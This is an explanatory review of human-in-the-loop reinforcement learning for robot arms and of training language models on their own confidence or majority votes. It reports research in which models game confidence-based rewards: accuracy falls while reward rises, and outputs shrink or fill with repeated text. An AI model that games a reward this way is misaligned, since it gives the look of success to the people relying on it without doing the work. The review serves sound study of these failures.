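The first step is to train a classifier to tell images of the finished task from all others. An operator steers the arm through the task about ten times while cameras record it, which takes around five minutes and produces some 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of anything else. The robot then receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. In tasks that involve grasping, the robot also receives a small penalty for using its gripper.

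The classifier detects success, as the electrical circuit did for the USB plug, but people have to build a new one for each task. It is usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but because it runs on every image, it can reward many failed attempts even with a low error rate. If it wrongly detected success in one out of every hundred images of a failed attempt, and its errors were independent, then at ten images a second it would reward 63% of failed ten-second attempts. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual figure would differ, but the risk is presumably why Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of the kinds of images it misclassifies.

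Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise. Its policy chooses movements from the camera images and the robot's own sensor readings. The operator watches with a hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that can steer the arm in any direction. If the robot gets stuck or is heading for a position it cannot recover from, the operator takes over and then hands control back. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. A low-level controller limits how hard the arm can push, so that random movements early in training don't break anything.

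The system stores experience in two buffers. The first starts with the demonstrations and also receives the live training steps in which the operator steers. The second holds every step from live training, including the robot's own. Every training batch draws half its examples from each buffer.

This gives the operator's movements a lot of weight. Suppose the robot has practised for an hour, the operator steered for 2,000 of the 36,000 steps (a little over three minutes), and the demonstrations contain another 2,000. The first buffer then holds 4,000 steps and the second 36,000. A correction by the operator comes up ten times as often in training as one of the robot's own movements, nine times through the first buffer and once through the second.

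The policy doesn't simply copy these movements. HIL-SERL uses an existing algorithm, RLPD, whose critic estimates Q-values and whose policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's choices, a measure of how varied they are, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts. If the operator took a clumsy route, the critic can learn that a quicker one gives a higher return, and the policy will move towards it.

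### Why long rescues mislead the critic

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task themselves. Long interventions cause the critic to overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how human takeovers can make the critic overvalue the robot's mistakes in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Suppose the robot jams the plug against the rim, the operator takes over ten steps later, and the plug is in after another 30. The final reward spreads back through all 40 steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, the movement that jammed the plug can end up with a value of about 0.67. That value would be accurate if the robot could carry out the same rescue, but early in training it can't, and its real chance of success from that position may be close to zero. Because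 the policy trains on the critic's estimates, it becomes more likely to jam the plug again. If the operator instead makes only a short correction, the robot has to finish the task itself, and if it fails, the critic gets evidence that the position was bad.

PACT is designed to remove the undeserved credit. A small network trained on the demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed. When the estimate drops before a takeover, PACT treats the steps in that stretch as a mistake and lowers their value targets if the critic rates the robot's movement above the operator's correction. It also trains the policy directly to move towards the correction. Over five tasks, PACT succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL in the same laboratory, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

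### What the corrections contributed

In Berkeley, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of twelve tasks, and the robots assembled the complete IKEA shelf in all ten attempts. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and six hours for the timing belt. In Luo and colleagues' training curves, the intervention rate over the latest 20 attempts fell to zero.

They also trained versions with less human input on three of the tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

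| Human input besides the classifier | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 49% average combines three quite different results. Flipping needed no corrections, and two rival methods reached 95% and 97% on it without them. The robot also learned to whip out the Jenga block without corrections, from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, because an operator can hardly correct a whip in mid-swing. Both tasks depend largely on one fast movement that the robot can refine by repetition. Corrections made a large difference when installing a memory card or a dashboard panel, which requires the robot to react to small misalignments.

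The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations instead of the 20 to 30 usual for full HIL-SERL, so a shortage of human data doesn't explain the gap. The demonstrations lacked examples from the awkward positions the robot got itself into, which is the weakness DAgger's theorem describes.

The top row is the closest these experiments come to testing an intrinsic drive. The entropy term in the policy's objective is a kind of intrinsic reward, because it encourages varied behaviour whether or not that behaviour succeeds. With that term and an automatic check, but no demonstrations or corrections, the robot never learned any of the three tasks. But entropy over actions is a weak drive compared with curiosity. Luo and colleagues did not test a robot that sought out unfamiliar contacts, which might have found the slot more often.

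The classifier specified the goal in every version, so the operators in HIL-SERL mainly helped the robot explore by getting it to places where it could earn the reward.

### Copying the corrections instead

An earlier method, HG-DAgger, also lets a person decide when to take over, but it trains the policy to imitate the corrections. Luo and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and aimed for a comparable number of takeovers. Over the ten tasks on which they ran it, the average success rate was 54%, with a range from 2% for the timing belt to 95% for clipping a cable into place. (Their published average of 49.7% includes flipping and Jenga, where the comparison policy copied demonstrations only.)

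A policy trained by imitation cannot learn that one correction worked better than another, so inconsistent corrections train it toward conflicting actions. It also copies the operator's pace. The HIL-SERL robots averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitators, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one.

The HIL-SERL robots seem to have learned some behaviors through their own practice. When the researchers forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot grasped the part again. If a USB connector sat badly in the gripper, the robot released it and picked it up again before trying to insert it. Luo and colleagues attribute this to exploration during training, through which the critic could associate a poor grasp with the failed insertion that followed.

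### Treating the takeover itself as a signal

HIL-SERL uses the operator's movements but ignores the judgement behind a takeover, which is that something was going wrong. RLIF, a method that Jianlan Luo, the lead author of the HIL-SERL work, and other researchers published in 2023, relies on that judgement. As Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++*, it turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward and trains the policy by reinforcement learning. In its simplest form the reward is

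$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a takeover begins at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because of discounting, a later takeover reduces the robot's return less, so the robot learns to delay takeovers and eventually to avoid them. The method needs no success classifier, and the operator's steering doesn't have to be close to optimal, because the robot learns from the timing of the takeover.

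This makes the operator's decisions the only specification of the goal. A robot that nobody interrupts receives the highest possible total reward, 0, whatever it is doing. If the operator waits while it hovers harmlessly above the socket, hovering is an optimal policy. The operator therefore has to interrupt idleness as reliably as mistakes. The robot also receives no larger penalty for a takeover that prevents damage than for one made out of impatience.

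HACO, a related method developed for driving, learns entirely from how people intervene, without a task reward. When Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *OHP-RL*, it succeeded in 0% of attempts at pressing a bell, 6% at pushing a ball and 4% at moving a sandbag. HACO differs from RLIF, and this was a single comparison by researchers with a rival method, but it suggests that interventions alone may provide too little information for learning such tasks.

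OHP-RL keeps the task reward and adds the operator's judgement to it. At each takeover, the system records the operator's movement and the one the policy had proposed. Training then pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a strength based on

$$\beta = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the critic values the operator's movement at 0.8 and the policy's current choice at 0.3, the strength is 0.62. It drops below 0.5 once the policy's choice looks better. The method succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68% of attempts at the three tasks, against 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. When Mo and colleagues removed the ordinary reinforcement learning objective from the policy's training, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%.

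In the sandbag task, operators normally moved the arm near a good path, but in one experiment they only pulled it away to a safe area. Success with OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%. With SiLRI, which relies more on imitating the operator, it fell from 66% to 30%. Poor steering therefore does less harm when the robot also learns what it should not have done, which gives some support to the idea behind RLIF.

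### Faster learning with ReF-HIL

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest of the 2026 results. On five tasks, the robot reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. Learning to pick up a plug from a table and insert it into a power strip took about 41 minutes.

ReF-HIL learns more from the same human data in two ways. First, a separate critic, trained mainly on demonstrations and on takeovers that ended in success, proposes a reference movement for each situation and estimates its value. Training penalizes the robot's main critic for valuing that movement below the estimate, but not for valuing it higher. Without this penalty, a critic trained on few successes tends to undervalue the early steps of a long task. Second, each takeover lowers the values of up to ten robot movements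 just before it, and the operator can mark a position as beyond recovery.

The other addition is a limit on how far the policy can stray from movements people have made. Within that limit, the policy can choose whatever the critic rates highest, but if it goes further, training pushes it back towards the reference movement.

Removing the separate critic hurt most in the longest task, routing two branches of a cable, where success fell from 95% to 46.7%. The fence helped less consistently, and the robot did slightly better at assembling a gear without it. Shaoyin Luo and colleagues also trained a version that kept imitating people inside the fence. After about 70 minutes of cable routing, it had reached 45% success and still needed help in 11.3% of steps, while the standard version had reached 90% and needed no help. They ran each version only once, but the result fits with HIL-SERL's advantage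 over HG-DAgger. Both suggest that imitation helps a robot get started but can hold it back later.

### Handing the rescues to a machine

If operators mostly rescue robots from the same few kinds of trouble, software might learn to do it. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system that watches for lack of progress. A value network, trained beforehand on successful and failed attempts, gives the current situation a score $V_t$ between 0 and 1. The system then adds up how far recent progress fell short of a minimum rate:

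$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\left[0.005 - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\right]$$

and steps in when its prediction of $R_t$ reaches zero. Suppose the score has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps. Each term in brackets is 0.005, the total comes to about 0.02, and the system takes over. If the score had been rising by 0.02 a step, the total would be about −0.06. A drop of 0.05 in the latest step, after seven such rises, would still leave it slightly below zero, so a single awkward moment does not trigger a rescue.

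The system chooses where to go by searching a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation and retrieving a better position that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards that position. A person can still step in if something looks unsafe.

Deng and colleagues report that people controlled 14.6% of steps across five tasks, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone, a 57% reduction. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, that is a difference of seven attempts in 100 and could be due to chance. The intervention rate covers only the new training runs, not any human work that went into the earlier attempts from which the system learned to recover.

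UniIntervene's detector stays fixed while the robot improves, but in UniIntervene++ an agent learns during training what should control the robot. It can leave control with the robot's own policy, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or call a program that performs the task using a plan and the objects' estimated positions. The agent loses some reward for calling for help and for taking a long time. From time to time the system withholds all help for a while, because otherwise it might never detect that the robot no longer needs it.

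Lin and colleagues report that people controlled an average of 0.77% of steps with their method, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL, and that their method succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. But a person or a machine still helped the robot in 56.04% of steps. This help declined during training in a ring-moving task, where the share of control held by the robot's own policy rose from 36% to 91%.

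Most of that help depended on the task program. When Lin and colleagues removed it in two tasks, success fell to 0% in both, the same as with no help. When they removed only the steering towards demonstrations, success was still 50% and 47%. The program specified, for example, that after closing the gripper on nothing the robot should open it and try again. Human effort during training fell almost to zero because people had built knowledge of the task into the system beforehand.

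### How HIL-SERL fared elsewhere

Each of these groups ran HIL-SERL for comparison, and none matched the results from Berkeley. The averages below give equal weight to each task.

| Rerun by | Tasks | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 84% | 54% |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 81% | 34% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 58% | 47% |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 50% | No average given |
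| Shaoyin Luo and colleagues | 5 | 5% | No average given |

The most surprising result is that HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, although it had done better in the Berkeley experiments. HIL-SERL succeeded in 16.7% of attempts at pushing a block into place, 1.7% at unscrewing a cap, 6.7% at assembling a gear, and none at inserting the plug or routing the cable. HG-DAgger managed 86.7% on the block and 76.7% on the cap. Training time may explain part of the reversal, since ReF-HIL needed at most about an hour, while the Berkeley robots usually trained for longer. The robots, sensors and controllers also differed.

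The reruns were all done by researchers who were proposing an improvement and presumably knew their own system best. The reruns are also not fully independent, because Ziwei Wang of Nanyang Technological University co-wrote three of the five papers. Even so, the spread from 5% to 100% suggests that HIL-SERL depends heavily on the operator and the details of the set-up. When HIL-SERL was used to wipe a whiteboard, a human had to control the robot for 30.5% of steps in one Nanyang experiment and 63.1% in another.

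Takeovers described as "occasional" can take up much of a training run, even if the intervention rate reaches zero by the end. In the three reruns that measured this share, a person was steering for between a third and just over half of the time.

### Correcting robots that already have a policy

A robot that starts with a reasonable policy should need fewer human takeovers. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy for a wheeled, two-armed robot on 80 to 200 demonstrations of each task. They then froze that policy and trained a second network, HiRe-MoMa, to make limited adjustments to the robot's movements.

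The operator stepped in only when failure was imminent but still avoidable, and did not know which method was being trained. With HiRe-MoMa, the operator controlled 15–20% of steps early on and 0–3% near the end. Average success rose from 39.2% to 75% after 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task.

HiRe-MoMa's critic learns from corrections by minimising

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,Q(s,a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}})}\right)$$

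which is the Bradley-Terry loss for preference comparisons, with Q-values in place of the totals for two clips. Each takeover counts as a statement that the operator's movement was better. This contributed less than a change to the network. On two of the tasks, success rose from 50% to 85% when Gong and colleagues gave the wheels and the arms separate networks, and to 92.5% when they added the loss. Copying the corrections made the robot much worse than it had been at the start, with an average of 6.7% over all three tasks. The researchers tested each version in only 20 attempts per task and did not repeat the training runs.

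The policy that HiRe-MoMa adjusts is small and can do only one task. Much larger models learn from recordings of many robots and tasks and take instructions in words, but in one comparison this broad pretraining did not replace practice where the task required great precision. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on 20 demonstrations per task without any corrections. It picked up an eggplant in 95% of attempts but inserted a memory card in only 10%, and it averaged 54% over five tasks. HIL-SERL, with corrections and practice, averaged 81% on the same tasks and 85% on the memory card.

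In late 2025, Physical Intelligence combined the two approaches in π\*0.6. The model trains on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections that operators make while it works. A value function learns from the outcomes of attempts and estimates which actions were better than expected. During training, the policy receives a label based on this estimate as an extra input, except that the researchers label every human correction as good. When the robot is working, the input can be set to "good" so that the policy aims to produce only good actions. The researchers reported that this method more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved its failures. These figures combine the effects of practice and corrections, so they do not show how much the corrections added.

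### What people still had to provide

These systems explore through demonstrations, takeovers and random variation, without a curiosity reward. Demonstrations and takeovers bring the robot close to success, random variation in its movements lets it complete the task, and an external reward indicates when it has succeeded. The automated rescue methods also depend on the goal, because they use estimates of progress towards the task. Novelty alone would be a poor guide here, because a robot arm above a circuit board can keep making new movements that miss the slot.

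HIL-SERL used a scripted movement to return the task to its starting position where possible, but in some tasks an operator had to reset the scene by hand. The intervention rate excludes this work and the time the operator spends watching. Gong and colleagues needed one supervising operator for every run and do not consider their robot reliable enough to work unsupervised around people.

The tasks were short. HIL-SERL's robots took 2.4 to 13.6 seconds on each timed task. To assemble the whole IKEA shelf, Luo and colleagues divided the job into three parts, trained a policy for each and connected them with scripts. They are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks. In HiRe-MoMa's longest task, the robot had up to 80 seconds to move a piece of bread from one table to a plate on another. Its score after training was only 40%, with half credit for a successful grasp. Gong and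 colleagues attribute much of this to the robot's limited reach and sticking wheels.

Mo and colleagues found that tasks with a clearly recognisable end state had higher success rates than tasks whose results varied, such as putting down a sandbag that changes shape. Recognising a seated memory card is simple for a classifier trained on 200 images of one, but collecting 200 images that define a tidy kitchen would be much harder. If the classifier learned the wrong definition, an operator's corrections to the robot's movements would not fix it.

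HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. Luo and colleagues did not test their robots in unstructured surroundings or under widely varying conditions. The policies could handle a moving circuit board because they use positions measured relative to the gripper's starting point and were trained from many starting points. A different model of board would probably require new images, new demonstrations and another hour or two of training with a human operator.

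## Language models trained on their own confidence

The robots trained with HIL-SERL needed a classifier to detect success, and a language model learning to solve mathematics problems usually needs an answer key. Someone has to write the key, and for the hardest problems there may be nobody who can. Since 2025, researchers have tried replacing the key with a reward for the model's own confidence. This is more promising for a language model than for a robot arm, because the language model has already learned a great deal from human text, so its confidence may be a fair guide to whether it is right.

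### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a finished solution is an attempt.

Intuitor, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a quantity they call self-certainty. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write it as

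$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the model's distribution over the next token. $U$ gives every token the same probability, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from that. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an even split earns 0, a split of 60 to 40 earns about 0.02, and a split of 90 to 10 earns about 0.51.

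Other methods reward low entropy, which is a similar idea:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The even split has an entropy of 0.69 and the 90-to-10 split has 0.33, so the second again gets a higher reward. A variant averages the log-probabilities of only the tokens that the model picked.

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses only the final answers. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues, who published it in 2025, have the model solve the same problem several times and treat the most common answer as the key:

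$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is the majority answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If five of eight solutions end in 42, those five earn 1 and the other three earn nothing, whatever the true answer is.

Like curiosity, these rewards are intrinsic because they do not depend on an answer key. But they favour what the model already predicts well, unlike curiosity, which rewards an agent for finding what it predicts badly.

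### Why training on confidence sharpens a model

He and colleagues worked out where such training leads, using TTRL as the main case. Developers often train language models to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression has a known form,

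$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since TTRL's reward is either 1 or 0, the best update multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the other solutions alone, and then rescales everything. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$, its new probability is

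$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Let $\beta = 1$, so that the factor is about 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the correct one has 0.35, and other answers share the remaining 0.25. Multiplying 0.40 by the factor gives 1.09, which brings the total to 1.69. Dividing by this total raises the wrong answer to about 0.64 and lowers the correct one to about 0.21. After another round, starting from the updated model, they are at about 0.83 and 0.10.

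The model found the correct answer about a third of the time before training, and after two rounds it rarely does. If the answer at 0.40 had been correct, the same two rounds, with identical rewards, would have raised the model's accuracy from 40% to 83%.

He and colleagues proved the sharpening theorem, which states that if this process continues, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. The final model therefore always gives the answer that was most common at the start. Near the end, each optimal round at $\beta = 1$ reduces the other answers' combined probability to about 37% of its previous value. He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for rewards based on the probability of the chosen tokens, but treat self-certainty separately because it can be high even when the model picks an unlikely token.

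The figures in the example are for optimal updates, but real training takes one small step per round and moves only part of the way. The proof assumes that each step makes at least some minimum progress and that the majority answer never changes. The second assumption suits large samples. With only eight solutions, an answer with probability 0.35 will often get more votes than one with probability 0.40. In a check on four single problems with 1,024 solutions per step, the majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to at least 98.5% by the fiftieth.

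The second round in the example also depends on measuring the penalty from the updated model. If training always measured it from the original model, the best policy would stay at 0.64. A strong penalty could therefore stop the sharpening in principle, though it would also limit what the model could gain. The penalty that He and colleagues tried was far too weak for that. At $\beta = 0.005$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, and the penalty delayed the collapse in their experiments by only about 40 steps.

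### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 competition math problems. One version learned from the answer key and another from the majority of its own eight answers. On three sets of test problems, the version without the key at first did at least as well as the version with it. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, which is a case of specification gaming.

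To see whether better settings would prevent this, they tested each of five rewards with different values for sampling randomness, updates per batch, the penalty, and solutions per problem. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. When they combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

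Adding more votes made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with eight. A larger vote measures the model's preference more accurately, so noise in the votes can't be the main cause of the collapse.

The models failed in different ways depending on the reward. Self-certainty and majority voting led to a gradual decline. A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution made the solutions very short, because that probability is a product over all the tokens. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token solution has a probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token solution 0.005. The two entropy-type rewards average over tokens instead and led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model predicts it almost perfectly. If a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy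 of 0.5, adding 100 tokens of repeated text at 0.02 lowers the average to 0.26 without improving the mathematics.

He and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, a somewhat stronger claim than their data support. Training on self-certainty stayed stable over one pass through the data with any number of solutions per problem, though it didn't improve the model much. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1, the share of majority-vote rewards that were correct stayed above 80% throughout the run. Meta's Llama models collapsed early, one of them by step 40.

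Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. A developer can therefore use a short run without a key to choose which model to train with one. He et al. estimate that this takes less than a fifth of the tokens needed to fully train all seven. The result also supports their explanation, since a model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness should both take longer to collapse when trained on confidence alone and have more to build on when a key is available.

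### Single problems and small datasets

To see how training changes individual answers, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 problems, 100 times over, with the log-probability reward. They tracked the model's default answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely token. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The two improvements came on problems where the solution with the highest reward was usually correct even though the default answer was wrong.

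Training on one problem can also change the model's answers to others. In six further runs, the model trained on problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. It grew more confident in those mistakes, but it also went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training data. These were the two problems that had flipped to correct when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable tests.

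Whether the model collapses depends heavily on the size of the dataset. With 32 or 128 problems, it stayed stable for 600 steps, and with 512 or more it collapsed. The result held in three repeated runs with 32 problems and three with 512. He et al. suggest that a model can become certain of 32 answers without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. TTRL suits small datasets because it trains directly on the problems one wants to solve. On a test set of 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady.

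They even trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers in training was correct, yet scores on two separate sets of competition problems rose. The model can't have learned any right answers from this reward, but it may have learned more general habits, such as finishing a solution and stating the result in the expected format. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. An early gain in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that its reward contained useful information, and most experiments in this area use Qwen models.

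### Programs instead of answers

Majority voting works when answers are numbers, but it is hard to count votes for programs without running them, because two correct programs can look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left voting out and tested four rewards based on token probabilities, including self-certainty and low entropy. Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor.

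They trained the R1-based model that had been stable in mathematics, this time on 6,753 programming problems, and compared the results with training on unit tests. The low-entropy reward did best early, with 16.6% of programs correct at step 30. Training on unit tests reached 15.4% at step 100 and was still improving, whereas all four intrinsic rewards levelled off or declined. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

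By step 100, solutions had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on tests still wrote about 5,300. Some of the early gain may have come from the initial shortening, because many of the original solutions probably hit the 8,192-token limit. Training also raised confidence for both correct and incorrect programs, so confidence distinguished between them less well.

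Both studies found that training on confidence helps early and harms later, but they disagree about which reward is safest. Self-certainty was among the most stable rewards in mathematics but declined the most in programming. He et al. had also expected that averaging over tokens would largely fix the tendency towards short answers, but answers still became short in the programming study, where all four rewards average over tokens.

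Training on a small set of target problems slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 16% to 10% over three passes of self-certainty training on 279 problems. This is compatible with the mathematics results, since 279 lies between the 128 problems that were safe and the 512 that were not, but it gives no reason to think that 128 is safe in general.

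An early phase without tests might still save some work. Jin and colleagues trained the self-certainty model from step 50 on unit tests for another 40 steps and got 15.1%, about the same as training on tests for 100 steps from the start. Starting from step 105, the same training gave only 12.0%, because by then the model's solutions were so uniform that the tests had little difference to reward.

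### Self-play with a few human examples

A model that writes its own problems could go on training after it has used up a fixed set. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues published in 2025, one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, answers them. The Solver learns from majority voting. The Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{a penalty for repetition}$$

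where $p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the majority. A question on which four of eight answers agree earns 1, one with seven in agreement earns 0.25, and one with all eight earns nothing. The aim is to produce questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, but a confusing question can divide the Solver just as well as a hard one.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), Yu and Huang later examined how R-Zero goes wrong. A measure of the variety of its questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. The measure then rose, but only because the questions had become much longer and so contained more distinct word pairs.

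Their remedy, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data. The Challenger gets up to five human examples each time it writes a question, and the Solver trains on both human and generated questions. Training skips questions that the Solver almost always or almost never gets right. The human examples come from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. R-Few used a random 1% or 5% of it, about 2,300 or 11,600 examples.

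The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Outside information | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | None added | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None added | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
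| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the 8B model, R-Few scored slightly higher with 5% of the human data than General-Reasoner did with all of it. The lead comes from one test, a set of American school competition problems on which R-Few was 7.5 points ahead. On the other eight tests, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9, which is still a good result for R-Few with so little data. On the 4B model, R-Few was 3.6 points behind full supervision. Yu and colleagues think larger models make better use of a few examples, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

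Part of the improvement over R-Zero came from the rule for skipping questions that are too easy or too hard, rather than from human data. Without that rule, the 8B model's average drops to about 55.3, which erases nearly half of the three-point lead. The human examples helped keep the questions varied and of a normal length. They also gave the developers some control over what the model learned. When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single subject, the model generally improved most in that subject.

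SPICE, from Bo Liu and colleagues in 2025, gets its outside information from documents. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question that the passage answers, and the Solver answers it without seeing the passage. The Solver's reward depends on the document's answer, not on a vote. People wrote the documents, but nobody had to label them for training. SPICE did better than R-Few on the 4B model and worse on the 8B model. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE report and ran the other methods themselves.

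A few human examples can greatly increase the variety of questions a model generates. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of 1,000 generated questions with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds a set contains. Without examples, the best score among several recent models was 12.0, from DeepSeek-V4. Drawing on a pool of 175 human-written instructions raised it to as much as 29.1. In another of their tests, models trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. A 7B model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or made it worse.

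### Intrinsic rewards alongside an outside check

Self-generated rewards are less risky when an external reward still defines success. They then only have to help the model explore or give it more frequent feedback.

ExTra deals with a weakness of GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments. GRPO has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

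$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Solutions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If all the solutions are correct, or all are wrong, then every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, therefore add a bonus for novelty, but only for correct solutions:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{similarity to the closest earlier solution} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

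A correct solution gets a bonus of 0.1 if its similarity to an earlier one is 0.9, and 0.6 if it takes a different approach and its similarity is 0.4. A wrong solution gets nothing, however original it is, so the model can't earn this reward by ignoring the task, as a curious agent in a game can.

On six sets of mathematics problems, the novelty bonus raised the 1.7B Qwen model's average accuracy by 4.0 points over plain GRPO. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 4.2 points. Sharpening tends to reduce this share, because a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts.

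ExTra also uses the model's confidence, but to choose where to search. When the model nearly always fails at a problem, ExTra picks the partial solution with the lowest average entropy and has the model continue from there. Low entropy was only weakly linked to a promising start, with a correlation of −0.23 across 600 partial solutions. A weak guide is enough because the answer check still decides whether the finished solution earns a reward. On its own, this technique added 0.9 points to accuracy and slightly reduced success over 16 attempts. Combined with the novelty bonus, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points and success over 16 attempts by 6.8. The combined gains were smaller on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

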